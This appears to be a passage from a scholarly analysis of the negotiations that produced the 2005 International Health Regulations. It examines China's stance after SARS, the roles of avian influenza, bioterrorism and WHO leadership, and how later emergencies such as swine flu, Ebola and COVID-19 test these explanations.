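|---|---|---|
| Unofficial reports | Reluctant to have the text refer to "rumours" | China accepted the phrase "sources other than notifications or consultations" |
| A list of named diseases | Strongly opposed at first | The final text names diseases that states must always report, including SARS |
| WHO investigation teams | Opposed to visits without consent | The Assembly had already called for collaboration with national authorities in May 2003 |
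| Application of the rules to "all countries" | Opposed, because Taiwan might use the phrase to deal with WHO directly | China accepted "all people" instead |
| Taiwan as a separate party | Opposed | Member states rejected a proposal by Nicaragua that would have allowed it |

China's acceptance of a provision letting WHO use unofficial reports is the best evidence that SARS changed China's position. China had held back when the Assembly backed WHO's alert network in 2001, and unofficial reports had humiliated it in 2003, yet it now settled for a change to the provision's wording. Open opposition would have reminded everyone of the cover-up. But China also had less to gain from opposition by then, because WHO was already using such reports and the Assembly had endorsed the practice in May 2003.

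China was much less flexible over Taiwan. Sha Zukang, who led its delegation at the first two sessions, said that health was very important but sovereignty and territorial integrity were more so. He also warned that the Regulations could not be universal without China. Taiwan's request to take part had won widespread international sympathy, so this stance probably lost China some of the goodwill it was trying to regain. In May 2005 China signed a memorandum with the WHO Secretariat that let Taiwanese medical experts take part in WHO activities, but under restrictive procedures.

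Huang finds that China also wanted to look responsible in the tobacco treaty negotiations. Its delegation included the state tobacco monopoly, which shared its management with the world's largest cigarette maker. Tobacco provided 8 per cent of China's fiscal revenue in 2002. Near the end of the talks, the monopoly refused to accept picture warnings covering at least 30 per cent of a cigarette packet, which forced the delegation to reopen the negotiations.

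The talks on the health regulations involved only three Chinese agencies, and none of them stood to lose from the new rules. The health ministry, which took the lead, and the quarantine agency could even use the new duties to ask for bigger budgets. China may therefore have been flexible as much because agreeing required little sacrifice at home as because SARS had embarrassed it.

The evidence suggests that shame played a limited role in the reform. It probably made China less willing to publicly resist unofficial reporting, but China did not lead the campaign for new rules and continued to defend its control over what happened on its territory.

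### Was SARS a watershed?

*China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* finds that after SARS, China released information about contagious diseases faster than it had in early 2003 and worked more willingly with international organisations. But local officials still responded slowly, and some places lacked the technical capacity to detect sudden outbreaks.

Some of this change began before SARS, which may have strengthened China's policy of taking part in international health agreements but did not create it. The study cites China's signature of the tobacco treaty as a sign of its new willingness to engage, but China had been negotiating that treaty since October 2000. Before the second round of talks, the State Council had told the delegation to work for a successful treaty.

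The same study cites China's quick reaction to swine flu in 2009, when Wen called a cabinet meeting before the country had a single reported case. This was a fairly easy test, because a government risks little embarrassment by being open about a disease that began abroad. Zhou notes that the pandemic was less contentious for China partly because people did not see it as a Chinese virus.

### Did China expect to bend the rules?

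On a more sceptical reading, China accepted the 2005 Regulations because it expected it could bend them, as they carried no penalties and left room for delay. In 2004, *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* warned that another cover-up was likely without fundamental political change. Local officials still answered to their superiors rather than to the public, and holding them personally responsible for SARS cases gave them a new reason to lie. Even after the reversal of April 2003, the reported numbers tended to fall when senior leaders demanded fewer cases.

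COVID-19 partly confirmed this warning. WHO learned of an outbreak in Wuhan from online reports and asked China about it on 1 January 2020. China replied two days later. But police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease, and Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January, 19 days after WHO's first request. China was faster than in 2003, when more than two months passed between WHO's first approach and the Party's order to report accurately, but it was still too slow for a virus that spread so easily.

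China's leaders may also have drawn a different lesson from SARS than other governments hoped. Zhou finds that they repeated the methods that had seemed to work in 2003, including mass mobilisation and strict central control. They may have learned that the Party could defeat an epidemic once it mobilised the country, without becoming much more willing to publicise one early.

None of this proves that China negotiated in bad faith. The pandemic began almost 15 years after the agreement, under different leaders, and local officials who hide bad news can cause delays even when the central government intends to comply. But China does not seem to have found the Regulations very burdensome. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly Debate On Improving Emergency Response* reports that when the Assembly debated reform during the pandemic, the United States had proposed changes, while China said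 it firmly supported the existing framework.

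## Avian influenza and bioterrorism in the negotiating record

Besides SARS, governments negotiating the new Regulations feared avian influenza and bioterrorism. In 2004 and 2005 an avian influenza virus was killing people in South-East Asia and seemed capable of starting a pandemic. The anthrax letters of 2001 had shown that somebody could spread a disease on purpose. Both fears gave governments reason to want earlier warning of outbreaks, but neither arose at the right time to have broken the deadlock by itself.

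### What the dates rule out

Fear of biological weapons predates the anthrax letters. Fidler traces it to revelations in the early 1990s about Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, and to the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had also attempted biological attacks. Davies and colleagues list such weapons among the worries that preceded the Assembly's request for a revision in May 1995. This fear may therefore have helped a little to start the revision, alongside plague and Ebola. But it persisted while the revision stalled, and most governments still took little interest in the Regulations after the letters made it far more acute in the autumn of 2001.

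Avian influenza came too late to explain the decision to negotiate. The H5N1 strain had infected people in Hong Kong in 1997 without any visible effect on the revision. It reappeared in February 2003, just as SARS was emerging. Kamradt-Scott (2015), in *Pandemic Influenza*, counts two confirmed human cases and a suspected third at that time, with two deaths. The large outbreaks became known only the following winter. South Korea reported infected poultry in December 2003 and Viet Nam in early January 2004, and by February the virus had reached poultry in at least nine countries and territories.

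Viet Nam confirmed its first human case of avian influenza in January 2004, after the Assembly had called for the revision to be completed and WHO had finished its full draft, dated 12 January. The outbreaks of 2004 therefore cannot explain the Assembly's decision or the draft, but they may help explain why governments kept working on the text for another sixteen months.

### Avian influenza during the negotiations

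Six months after the SARS outbreak ended, health workers in Viet Nam were still watching for its return when they noticed a cluster of patients with severe respiratory disease at a children's hospital in Hanoi. They were the first human cases of H5N1 avian influenza in 2004. WHO counted 108 cases and 54 deaths between the start of 2004 and June 2005, the month after the Assembly adopted the new Regulations.

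SARS had killed 14 times as many people in much less time. Nearly all the influenza patients had caught the virus directly from poultry, and governments feared what would happen if it began to spread easily between people. In February 2004 a cluster of cases in one family raised fears that this had already happened. WHO calculated that if a pandemic strain infected a little under half of the world's 6.5 billion people and killed only 1% of those infected, about 30 million would die. Even without a pandemic, the virus had cost Asia's poultry sector an estimated $10 billion by May 2005, about a third of what WHO estimated SARS had cost.

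The regional consultations on the draft began in March 2004, so delegates at all of them could have known about the outbreaks. At the meeting for the Western Pacific, the region hit hardest by H5N1, government representatives said repeatedly that broader Regulations would help them respond to the virus. WHO's South-East Asia region includes Thailand and Indonesia, which both had infected poultry. Its meeting also strongly supported a revision, but the conclusion that Davies and colleagues quote gives SARS, not influenza, as its example of a new disease. When the Intergovernmental Working Group met, delegates cited SARS more often than any other example.

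Davies and colleagues had reason to notice references to SARS, because they argue that it changed what governments expected of each other. Their finding is still plausible. Delegates who wanted to explain why an outbreak abroad mattered could point to what SARS had done to Toronto and Singapore, whereas the feared influenza pandemic had not happened. Fidler also treats influenza as a secondary influence, writing that the 2004 outbreaks gave the revision "another boost".

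Some of the governments with most at stake also backed openness outside Geneva. In November 2004, the month of the first negotiating session, health ministers from South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea met in Bangkok and promised to share information about avian influenza promptly and openly. This was much the same duty that their diplomats were negotiating for all serious outbreaks. The ministers also asked WHO to help find money for countries that could not afford to control avian influenza.

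Avian influenza led to less protection from trade restrictions for countries that reported outbreaks. During the consultations and negotiations, governments often cited H5N1 alongside SARS when they argued that restrictions should be proportionate and that WHO should be able to judge whether they had a scientific basis. Other governments objected that this would interfere with their rights under the World Trade Organization's agreement on health-related trade measures. Even countries with infected poultry used those rights against each other, as China did when it stopped importing Thai poultry in 2005. The final text gives WHO no power to overturn such restrictions.

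### The mark of influenza on the text

Influenza clearly changed the Regulations in one respect. WHO's draft of January 2004 had no list of diseases, so governments would have judged every event by the four questions in the decision chart. Governments disagreed over whether to have a fixed list, and in September 2004 WHO offered a compromise. They would have to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS, or of polio in an area that had eliminated it. The list did not include influenza, although H5N1 had been spreading for months.

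An expert group revised the chart in February 2005 to add human influenza caused by a new subtype, which covers H5N1, and governments adopted that version. A health ministry using only the four questions might have decided that one sick poultry farmer was neither a serious event nor a danger to other countries. The revised chart requires it to report the case anyway. H5N1 is the most likely reason for the change, because the experts met a month after Viet Nam had become the worst-affected country.

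It is harder to tell how much influenza helped keep the negotiations going. The Assembly had already set May 2005 as the date for adoption, and China had confirmed a new case of SARS in January 2004, so governments had other reasons to keep working. But because of influenza, the argument for early warning did not depend on memories of 2003. Kamradt-Scott describes growing alarm about the virus as officials gathered in Geneva to adopt the text. In 2006, when human cases were at their peak, the Assembly asked governments to apply the new rules to avian influenza voluntarily, a year before the rules came into force.

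Influenza therefore probably helped sustain the reform, and it shaped one provision. It did not start the reform, and there is little evidence that it slowed the talks.

### What the anthrax letters changed

The anthrax letters infected 22 people, far fewer than SARS or avian influenza. According to WHO, AIDS had already brought outbreaks into debates about national security, but the letters made them a high priority for defence and intelligence officials.

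These officials had a practical reason to care about public health. An attacker may release a germ without announcing it, and the first sign may be a few patients with what looks like flu. To notice in time, a government depends on its doctors, laboratories and reporting systems, or on another country's if the attack happens abroad. The 1969 Regulations offered little help in detecting such an attack.

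According to Davies and colleagues, WHO's outbreak network, GOARN, at first drew its strongest support from poor countries that often suffered outbreaks. After the letters, it also gained wide support among high- and middle-income countries that feared a biological attack.

In May 2002 the Assembly passed a resolution on the public health response to biological, chemical and radiological dangers, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Fidler cites it as approval for WHO's plan to extend its work beyond infectious disease to any serious health risk that crossed borders. The anthrax letters made governments more receptive to this plan, but it dated from January 2001, months before the letters were sent. In April 2001 the WHO Secretariat had also warned the Assembly that the intentional use of infectious agents was increasingly possible.

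Governments that became more interested in surveillance did not necessarily become more interested in revising the Regulations, because they could support GOARN, which was already working without new rules. Some of the governments most worried about bioterrorism also had their own forum, the Global Health Security Initiative, founded by Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Mexico and the United States. Of these, only the United States was among the six states that had sent WHO written comments on the revision by the end of 2002. If fear of bioterrorism had been enough to revive the reform, we would expect more of them to have commented.

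The attacks of 2001 may even have delayed WHO's work. Davies and colleagues think the attacks distracted both governments and WHO, as did the "War against Terror", the war in Iraq and talks on biological weapons. Kamradt-Scott suggests that the terrorist attacks and the war also drew attention away from pandemic influenza. A delay is difficult to prove, since the revision was already moving slowly before these distractions, but the possibility is another reason to doubt that the anthrax letters sped up the revision.

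They may have helped less directly, by preparing governments to understand SARS. After the letters, officials worried about a smallpox attack. According to WHO, they imagined that doctors would miss the early cases, infected passengers would carry the virus abroad before they felt ill, hospitals would run out of room, and travel to affected areas would collapse. Much of this happened during SARS. Officials who had spent a year thinking about smallpox may have understood more quickly why they needed to know about an outbreak in Guangdong. However, WHO wrote its account after SARS, and hindsight may have made the connection seem clearer than it was.

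### The dispute over deliberate release

Bioterrorism caused difficulties in the negotiations. WHO's draft of January 2004 defined disease as a harmful illness with a biological, chemical or radiological source, and Fidler attributes this definition to the threat from weapons of mass destruction. Under a separate article, a government that had evidence of the intentional release of a dangerous agent on its territory would have to give WHO all relevant public health information, materials and samples.

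Governments were wary from the start of extending the Regulations to chemical and radiological events and to deliberate release. WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004), which Fidler quotes, records that they wanted the Regulations to cover events of biological or unknown origin, but thought these extensions would "need further discussion".

One concern among governments was that WHO would duplicate or interfere with the work of other international bodies, which already dealt with nuclear, industrial and maritime accidents. WHO commissioned a legal analysis, written mainly by Fidler, which found few conflicts with existing treaties. WHO then revised the provisions concerned and added articles on cooperation with other organisations. It also had a good medical argument for the wider scope. Patients often fall ill before anyone knows whether the cause is a germ, a chemical or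 radiation, so a rule limited to infections might not apply until doctors had identified the cause. Governments eventually accepted this argument.

The article on deliberate release proved harder to settle. The United States was its most prominent supporter and proposed amendments to it at the first negotiating session in November 2004. Brazil proposed deleting it, as did Iran on behalf of the states in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. Opponents feared that the article would draw WHO into disputes over weapons and damage its work on public health. Health ministries report unusual outbreaks to get help, but a government has a new reason to stay silent if the report could also become evidence that the country has a weapons programme or has failed to control terrorists.

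The dispute also brought an older argument about arms control into the talks. In *Negotiating the International Health Regulations* (2008), Mary Whelan, the Irish diplomat who chaired the talks, links the dispute to the weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that bans developing or possessing biological weapons. She describes political issues that were always in the background but that delegates seldom named. The Convention has no system for checking whether states comply. Its members began work on one in the mid-1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the effort collapsed. Some governments may have seen a duty to hand over samples as a form of weapons inspection, promoted by a country that had refused inspections under the Convention.

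Ten South American states, including Brazil, made a simpler objection in a joint paper from Montevideo early in 2005. They argued that the article was unnecessary because the general duty to report serious events already covered a deliberate release that endangered other countries. This narrowed the disagreement considerably, since these states accepted that a government should report a deliberately caused outbreak and objected only to a separate article about it.

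### The Security Council proposal

A proposal from a UN panel then made the issue more sensitive. In December 2004, between the first and second negotiating sessions, the panel, which advised Secretary-General Kofi Annan on threats to international security, recommended that the Security Council and WHO's Director-General agree on how to work together during a suspicious or overwhelming outbreak. The Director-General would keep the Council informed, and the Council could send experts who reported directly to it and order states to cooperate with WHO. The proposal covered natural epidemics as well as attacks.

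In theory, this would have given WHO a way to compel uncooperative governments, which the Regulations lacked. But Whelan was trying to persuade more than 190 countries to accept binding rules voluntarily, and she calls the threat of Council action "problematic". A government considering whether to accept a duty to report might wonder whether its reports would end up before the Council, where five powers have a veto and most countries have no seat. Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's biological defence laboratory at Porton Down, warned that WHO's effectiveness depended on its political neutrality and on states' belief that it was there to help them.

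People involved in the health negotiations told the officials in New York who were preparing Annan's response how delicate the talks were. In March 2005 Annan offered to use his own powers, in consultation with the Director-General, to bring an overwhelming outbreak to the Council's attention if it threatened international peace and security. He also called on governments to agree on the revised Regulations that May. It is unclear how much these contacts influenced him, but his intervention now supported the negotiators' deadline.

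The negotiators could not have kept the Security Council out of health emergencies even if they had all wanted to, because the UN Charter prevails over other international agreements. In June 2005, after the World Health Assembly had adopted the International Health Regulations, China argued that there was no accepted standard for deciding when a contagious disease threatened peace. It also argued that the Council should not repeat the work of other agencies. Fidler considers this a weak legal argument, since the Charter leaves that decision to the Council itself, but he notes that China might veto Council action on a natural outbreak.

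### The compromise of May 2005

Whelan's draft of January 2005 kept the article on deliberate release but put it and the definition of disease in square brackets, which mark text that governments have not agreed on. The experts who met in February made good progress on the decision chart, but they could not settle the political question of how to treat outbreaks that were not natural. That question was still open when the last session began on 12 May, as were disagreements over additional restrictions, reservations and the date on which the rules would take effect. Governments settled the question over the next two days by removing every mention of deliberate release while keeping the general duty to report.

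| | Drafts of 2004 and January 2005 | Article 7 of the 2005 Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The state has evidence of an intentional release on its territory | The state has evidence of an unexpected or unusual public health event that may be an international emergency |
| Cause of the event | A biological, chemical or radiological agent that somebody released on purpose | Any origin or source |
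| What the state must give WHO | All relevant public health information, materials and samples | All relevant public health information |

Read literally, the new Article 7 adds almost nothing to Article 6, which already requires governments to notify WHO of possible international emergencies. The decision chart already includes whether an event is unusual or unexpected. Fidler finds it unclear how the two duties differ. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* treats the unusual events in Article 7 as part of what a government must notify under Article 6.

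The vague wording let both sides accept the result. Opponents had removed the reference to weapons, and the text does not require WHO to decide whether a state has broken an arms control treaty. The definition of a health measure also excludes law enforcement and security measures. The United States kept the coverage it wanted, and on the day of adoption it stated that the Regulations applied to chemical, biological and radiological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Fidler reads the text the same way.

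WHO's decision to put smallpox on the new list in September 2004 may also reflect concern about bioterrorism. Smallpox no longer existed in nature, so a new case would almost certainly mean that the virus had escaped from a laboratory or that somebody had released it. But the list also includes polio, which WHO was trying to eradicate, so the aim may simply have been to learn at once if a disease returned to a place that had got rid of it.

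The compromise had one drawback that had little to do with terrorism. From January 2007 Indonesia refused to share H5N1 samples with WHO's influenza network, which uses such samples to track the virus and help develop vaccines. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* sets out competing views on whether the 2005 Regulations require governments to share samples. One view is that they do not, because the text requires only "public health information", which ordinarily means facts and not biological material.

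The negotiating history supports this view. The draft article listed samples separately from information, but the text governments adopted mentioned only information. The draft article applied only to deliberate release, so it would not have obliged Indonesia to share samples from a natural outbreak. But removing it left the Regulations with no express duty to provide samples.

### How much the dispute slowed agreement

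Fidler names deliberate release as one of the difficult issues that prolonged the negotiations, so it cannot explain the whole delay between the first session in November 2004 and the last in May 2005. The talks stopped in February partly because some delegations had not expected such rapid progress and had no instructions on the remaining questions. Without the article on deliberate release, governments would still have had to settle their differences over trade restrictions and Taiwan. The dispute delayed agreement by a few months at most, and the negotiators still met the Assembly's deadline.

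Bioterrorism therefore did more to slow the final negotiations than to start them. It gave the United States a stronger reason to want a broad duty to report, and it probably prepared some governments for the arguments they heard after SARS. But WHO had proposed the broad scope before the anthrax letters, and the governments that most feared an attack did little for the revision in the year after the letters. When those governments later asked for a rule on deliberate release, others agreed to it only after removing any mention of deliberate release.

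## What WHO officials and negotiators said about leadership

Several people who drafted and negotiated the new Regulations later described how they did it. Most worked for the WHO Secretariat, and their accounts are the most direct evidence that its leadership produced the agreement. But they had reason to think well of their own work, so their testimony is most useful where they admit failures or contradict each other.

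### The officials who ran the revision

David Heymann, an American epidemiologist, took charge of the revision in October 1995, when WHO's Director-General chose him to head a new programme on emerging diseases. According to Davies and colleagues, he wanted the world to be able to detect and respond to a serious outbreak within 24 hours. He also wanted reporting to become "expected and respected", even when it damaged a country's economy. WHO gave him so little money for the revision that he had to ask the Canadian and British governments for funds.

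Heymann later blamed member states for the delay. He recalled that they felt no urgency and "never engaged in earnest until after the SARS outbreak".

Johan Giesecke, who managed the revision between 1999 and 2000, thought that WHO's leaders had "very mild" interest in it and that it had almost no resources because the tobacco treaty took them all. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's outbreak response, said the organisation was turning towards global policy and health systems.

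Giesecke's account deserves more weight because it reflects badly on his own employer, although it also gives him an excuse for the slow progress while he was in charge. In the remarks Davies and colleagues quote, neither he nor Heymann blames the failed trial of syndrome reporting, which WHO ran while Heymann was responsible for the revision. Governments may have shown little interest in the late 1990s partly because WHO had nothing workable to offer them.

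If the tobacco treaty took resources away from the health regulations, its adoption in May 2003 should have freed some of them, just as SARS was drawing attention to the regulations. There is no evidence that WHO moved staff or money from one to the other, but the timing is a reason not to credit SARS with all the progress that followed.

Guénaël Rodier became head of the department responsible for outbreaks in early 2000. The next year he merged the small team revising the Regulations with Ryan's team, which was responding to outbreaks every week. Rodier's officials stopped trying to repair the 1969 text and wrote rules for what the outbreak team was already doing. "In effect, we started from scratch," he recalled. This is an exaggeration, because WHO's experts had proposed using unofficial reports in 1995, and the 1998 draft already required a scientific basis for trade restrictions.

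These four men tell the same story, but not independently. They worked in the same part of WHO, and most of their remarks come from work published in 2010 by Adam Kamradt-Scott, who co-wrote *Disease Diplomacy*. By then they all knew that agreement had followed SARS, which may have made the outbreak seem more decisive than it had at the time.

### What WHO did without clear authority

In April 2000 representatives of 67 institutions met in Geneva and agreed to form GOARN, the outbreak network. Its members include universities, laboratories, government agencies and aid organisations. When a government asks for help with an outbreak, members lend it specialists such as epidemiologists, laboratory scientists and doctors, usually for a few weeks. WHO coordinates the work and raises much of the money.

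In a report on SARS for the May 2003 World Health Assembly, the Secretariat wrote that WHO and its partners had investigated 538 outbreaks in 132 countries between January 1998 and March 2002. GOARN was not responsible for all of these investigations, since the count begins more than two years before it was created. But the figure shows that WHO was investigating outbreaks on a large scale while the revision was stalled.

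Many of these investigations began with unofficial reports. Since 1997 WHO had used the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a computer system developed by Canada's health department, to search more than 950 news feeds and online discussion groups for signs of disease. It picked up over 18,000 items a day, which software and human reviewers reduced to about 200 that deserved a closer look. WHO then tried to establish which outbreaks were real. The system supplied the first hint of about 40 per cent of the 200 to 250 outbreaks that WHO verified each year. *Hot Spots in a Wired World* puts the share of first news that came from informal sources of every kind higher, at about 65 per cent.

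WHO was open about this practice. *Rumors of Disease in the Global Village* (Grein, Kamara et al., 2000) described how the organisation checked such reports. Its eight authors included Heymann, Rodier and Ryan, and it was published in the month that GOARN began. Governments could therefore have objected to the use of unofficial reports years before SARS, but in 2001 the Assembly endorsed the network.

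Publishing what WHO learned was more difficult. Woodall, a scientist in Rio de Janeiro who wrote about internet disease reporting in 2001, noted that bureaucratic requirements limited what WHO could report. WHO also had reason to be careful, because member states had condemned its Director-General for publishing news of cholera in Guinea in 1970 without the government's notification.

During SARS, WHO became much bolder. At 2 a.m. Geneva time on 15 March 2003, Singapore's government told WHO that a doctor who had treated SARS patients was flying home from New York with symptoms. WHO identified the flight, and the German authorities isolated him and two relatives when it stopped in Frankfurt. Later that morning WHO issued an emergency advisory to travellers, doctors and health authorities. Its officials gave five reasons:

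- Nobody knew the cause of the disease.
- It endangered health workers and patients' families.
- No drug seemed to help.
- Many patients had quickly developed respiratory failure.
- It appeared to have spread from Asia to North America and Europe.

On 2 April WHO went further and advised people to postpone non-essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong. The Secretariat described its warnings of April and May as the toughest travel advisories in the organisation's history. The 1969 Regulations did not provide for them, and lawyers disputed whether WHO's constitution did.

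Heymann defended the advisories as a way to make governments' own travel advice more reasonable. He said one government had told its citizens not to visit Viet Nam because it could not guarantee them a flight home if they fell ill. Kamradt-Scott (2015) writes in *Managing Global Health Security* that WHO officials had another motive. They knew that many poor countries, particularly in Africa, could not detect or contain the virus, and they wanted to keep it from reaching those countries.

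### SARS as proof that the proposals worked

WHO's response to SARS put several of its 2002 proposals into practice before governments had agreed to them. Officials used unofficial reports, pressed a government for answers, sent teams to help and recommended measures to other countries. The Secretariat's report to the Assembly, dated 20 May 2003, called the outbreak "firm evidence" that the Regulations were needed and had to be updated. It also praised WHO's leadership at length.

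The report's best evidence is the difference between places the virus reached before and after the March alerts. Hanoi, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto had cases before the alerts, and all four had serious outbreaks. After the alerts, countries with imported cases prevented further infections or kept them to very low numbers. The report makes an exception for "provinces in China", which in WHO's usage include Taiwan, which had 344 cases by 18 May. Many hospital staff said the alerts had helped them recognise and isolate patients quickly.

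This comparison is much better evidence for alerting doctors than for advising against travel. The Secretariat itself attributed the low numbers to prompt detection and isolation of patients, strict infection control and contact tracing. The report also mentions that the United States may have had few cases because it had prepared its health system for an attack after the anthrax letters. Hospitals also did not need new international rules to isolate patients.

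GOARN's help is easier to credit to WHO. The network sent specialists to China, Hong Kong, Viet Nam and Singapore. WHO also persuaded 11 leading laboratories to share their results daily instead of competing, and they identified the virus within a month. Whatever governments thought of the travel advisories, they could see that a central organisation was useful in an emergency.

When the Assembly voted on 28 May 2003, however, WHO had not yet contained SARS. Viet Nam had stopped its outbreak a month earlier, but the virus was still spreading in mainland China and Taiwan. Full containment came in July, so it could influence the negotiations of 2004 and 2005 but not the vote.

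WHO's failures in China were useful to the Secretariat too. Its report credits the Canadian system with some of the earliest alerts to the outbreak there. Davies and colleagues write that WHO asked China about such an alert in January 2003, though other accounts say February. On either date, WHO could not make China give a full answer, which was a good argument for the proposed duty to respond to WHO's questions. But the Secretariat had wanted that duty since 2002, and it could cite both its successes and its failures as reasons to adopt proposals it had already written.

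### How the chair produced a text

At a symposium in Geneva in March 2007, Mary Whelan described the negotiations she had chaired. She admitted that she had known very little about the subject when WHO approached her in October 2004. She is often cited for the view that SARS gave the revision its urgency, but her evidence for this is second-hand, and she is a much better witness to what happened after she took over.

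The first session, in November 2004, went slowly. Whelan divided the work among three groups, but small delegations could not attend several meetings at once, so the groups had to meet at different times and had little time each. Many of the main negotiators did not know each other. They took their complaints to Whelan when they would have done better to talk to the delegations they disagreed with. After two weeks they had a compilation of drafts from six co-chairs, with much of the wording still in dispute. They could not agree to let Whelan write a new text, and she was reluctant to write one because she thought it might set the talks back.

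By late November, governments were asking Whelan for a text after all. She gathered a small group of WHO officials, who went through every article with her and tried alternative wordings. They left out proposals that seemed unlikely to win general support. Whelan dates the text to 20 January 2005, but the version WHO issued is dated 24 January. Only a handful of passages remained in square brackets, including those on personal data and on the right to take stricter measures than WHO recommended.

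Whelan took responsibility for the text and told governments that they could reopen any part of it. But she and the officials decided what to leave out, which largely determined what delegates would still argue about. Her drafting group therefore gave the Secretariat a good deal of influence while governments formally controlled the negotiations.

Whelan's text probably saved months. WHO had planned a second session of only five days, which would hardly have been enough to work through the compilation from November. Delegates from 153 states attended the session in February, according to WHO, and the regional groups accepted her text as a basis for the talks. She also had the delegates read the text together in one committee and send the hardest questions to smaller groups that anyone could join. The talks moved from the large UN building used in November to smaller rooms at WHO's headquarters,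 which she thought helped delegates to bargain.

Between sessions, David Byrne, by then the Director-General's special envoy, visited capitals to keep governments interested. Whelan calls his work useful but does not name the governments he visited or say that any changed its position, so it is hard to tell how much difference he made.

### Whelan's explanation for success

Whelan attributed the agreement mainly to an "absolute common sense of purpose". Governments agreed that outbreaks threatened them all and that no country could protect itself alone. She thought it also helped that governments regarded WHO as a technical forum, which kept the usual foreign policy attention away from the talks. She praised diplomats based in Geneva for building trust between delegations, and WHO's experts for wanting only a strong agreement.

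She doubted that anyone could easily repeat these conditions. She thought governments could "unite against the fear of the unknown" more easily than against a danger they already faced. A known disease affects some countries more than others, and those that expect to escape it have less reason to accept new duties. This fits the timing of the negotiations, which began more than a year after SARS ended, when nobody knew which country the next outbreak would hit hardest.

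Whelan's praise for WHO's experts is not independent evidence, because they wrote the text with her. She also describes more disagreement than the phrase "common sense of purpose" suggests. Governments shared an aim but argued about trade, sovereignty, money and the powers of the Director-General. On the last night, delegates approved the text paragraph by paragraph until about five in the morning. One delegation, which Whelan does not identify, made clear throughout that it was not joining the consensus. Nine days later, the Assembly adopted the Regulations unanimously.

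### The limits on the Director-General

Whelan saw no realistic alternative to having the Director-General decide when an outbreak had become an international emergency. Some delegations did not accept this at first. They knew the decision could do serious economic harm, which Canada had complained of after WHO's advisory for Toronto, and they wanted the Director-General to consult widely first. The final text authorised much of what WHO had done during SARS but added conditions.

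| What WHO did during SARS | Its authority in 2003 | What the 2005 Regulations say |
|---|---|---|
| Used unofficial reports | The Assembly had backed the alert network in 2001 | WHO may use them but must ask the government concerned to verify them |
| Published alerts about outbreaks | No specific rule | WHO must first consult the government concerned |
| Advised people not to travel | Disputed | The Director-General may recommend travel measures in an emergency, after hearing from an expert committee |
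| Publicly challenged a government's figures | No specific rule | If a government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO may tell other states what it knows |

The Director-General does not have to follow the committee's advice, but would find it awkward to ignore. Consulting the committee also takes time. In March 2003, WHO issued its emergency advisory within hours of the call from Singapore. Under the new rules, the Director-General would have had to convene the committee before making any formal recommendations that morning. Davies and colleagues think these procedures may leave the Director-General less free to act than in 2003, and that governments arguably intended this.

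Heath's *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (2016) emphasises instead that member states gave the Director-General broad new emergency powers. The two views use different baselines. The office gained a great deal of power compared with the 1969 Regulations, under which the Director-General could not declare an emergency, but it lost some freedom compared with what Gro Harlem Brundtland did as Director-General during SARS. Kamradt-Scott describes both changes and attributes the new controls to governments' worries about how independently WHO had acted.

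These worries about WHO's boldness may have given some governments a reason to finish the revision. Before SARS, a government that distrusted WHO could leave the new rules unwritten. After SARS, it knew that a Director-General might issue alerts and travel advice even without new rules, so it needed rules if it wanted to limit them. The Assembly's demand in May 2003 for a say in the criteria for alerts is consistent with this motive, but none of the officials mentions it, and it remains a guess.

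### Was leadership a cause or a condition?

WHO officials had built GOARN, written their proposals and planned a negotiation before they learned of SARS, but most governments had paid little attention. Their work was therefore not enough to break the deadlock. But if Giesecke is right that WHO's own leaders gave the revision only weak support in those years, the delay does not show what a determined Director-General could have achieved without an outbreak. Brundtland took a prominent role only once SARS had begun, so it is impossible to separate her influence from that of the outbreak.

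The agreement seems to have depended on the preparatory work. If Rodier's team had not already settled on a workable approach, SARS would probably have led only to another request for proposals, like the one in 1995, followed by more years of drafting.

Leadership looks more like a cause in the winter of 2004–05. By then governments wanted an agreement, but the text they had produced was full of disputed wording. Whelan and the WHO officials turned it into one that delegates could finish. Whelan thought the talks would probably have stalled indefinitely if they had continued past the May 2005 Assembly. She may have exaggerated that risk, since governments still had avian influenza as a reason to agree. But without her text they would very likely have missed the deadline.

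## Later emergencies as a test of the explanations

COVID-19 is evidence against the explanation that bigger shocks lead to stronger rules. It was a much bigger shock than SARS, but governments took longer to reach agreement and agreed on less. Almost seven years after the COVID-19 outbreak began, they have modestly amended the 2005 Regulations and adopted a separate treaty that no state can sign yet.

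### Influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

WHO first declared a public health emergency of international concern during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and it declared another in 2014 over Ebola in West Africa, which killed far more people than SARS. Neither emergency led governments to rewrite the Regulations. After each one, an expert committee reviewed how the Regulations had worked. According to Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, both committees stressed compliance with the existing text over changes to it. The only amendment in those years, adopted in 2014, made yellow fever vaccination certificates valid for life instead of ten years.

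Some people called for larger amendments. But as Fidler recalls in a 2024 article for Think Global Health, others feared that governments would use the opportunity to remove valuable provisions, such as WHO's right to act on unofficial reports. Governments therefore pursued reform outside the Regulations. Indonesia had withheld its H5N1 samples in a dispute over access to influenza vaccines, and governments dealt with that issue in a separate Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The Obama administration set up the Global Health Security Agenda, partly to help countries carry out duties they had already accepted.

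*Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations* (Chen, 2024) describes the history of the Regulations as a cycle in which states break the rules and then revise them. The emergencies of 2009 and 2014 do not fit this pattern, and fit better with the idea that a shock leads to new rules when it exposes a gap in the old ones. China's silence in early 2003 had broken no rule, so governments needed a new one, but by 2009 they already had a duty to report.

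The Ebola epidemic was a large outbreak mostly confined to poor countries, a kind of case missing from the comparison with earlier outbreaks. But it occurred after the 2005 Regulations were in force, so it cannot show whether such an outbreak would have advanced the negotiations that produced them.

### COVID-19 and the 2024 amendments

COVID-19 has killed more than 7 million people, about 9,000 times as many as SARS. Its economic losses were also far larger and affected every region.

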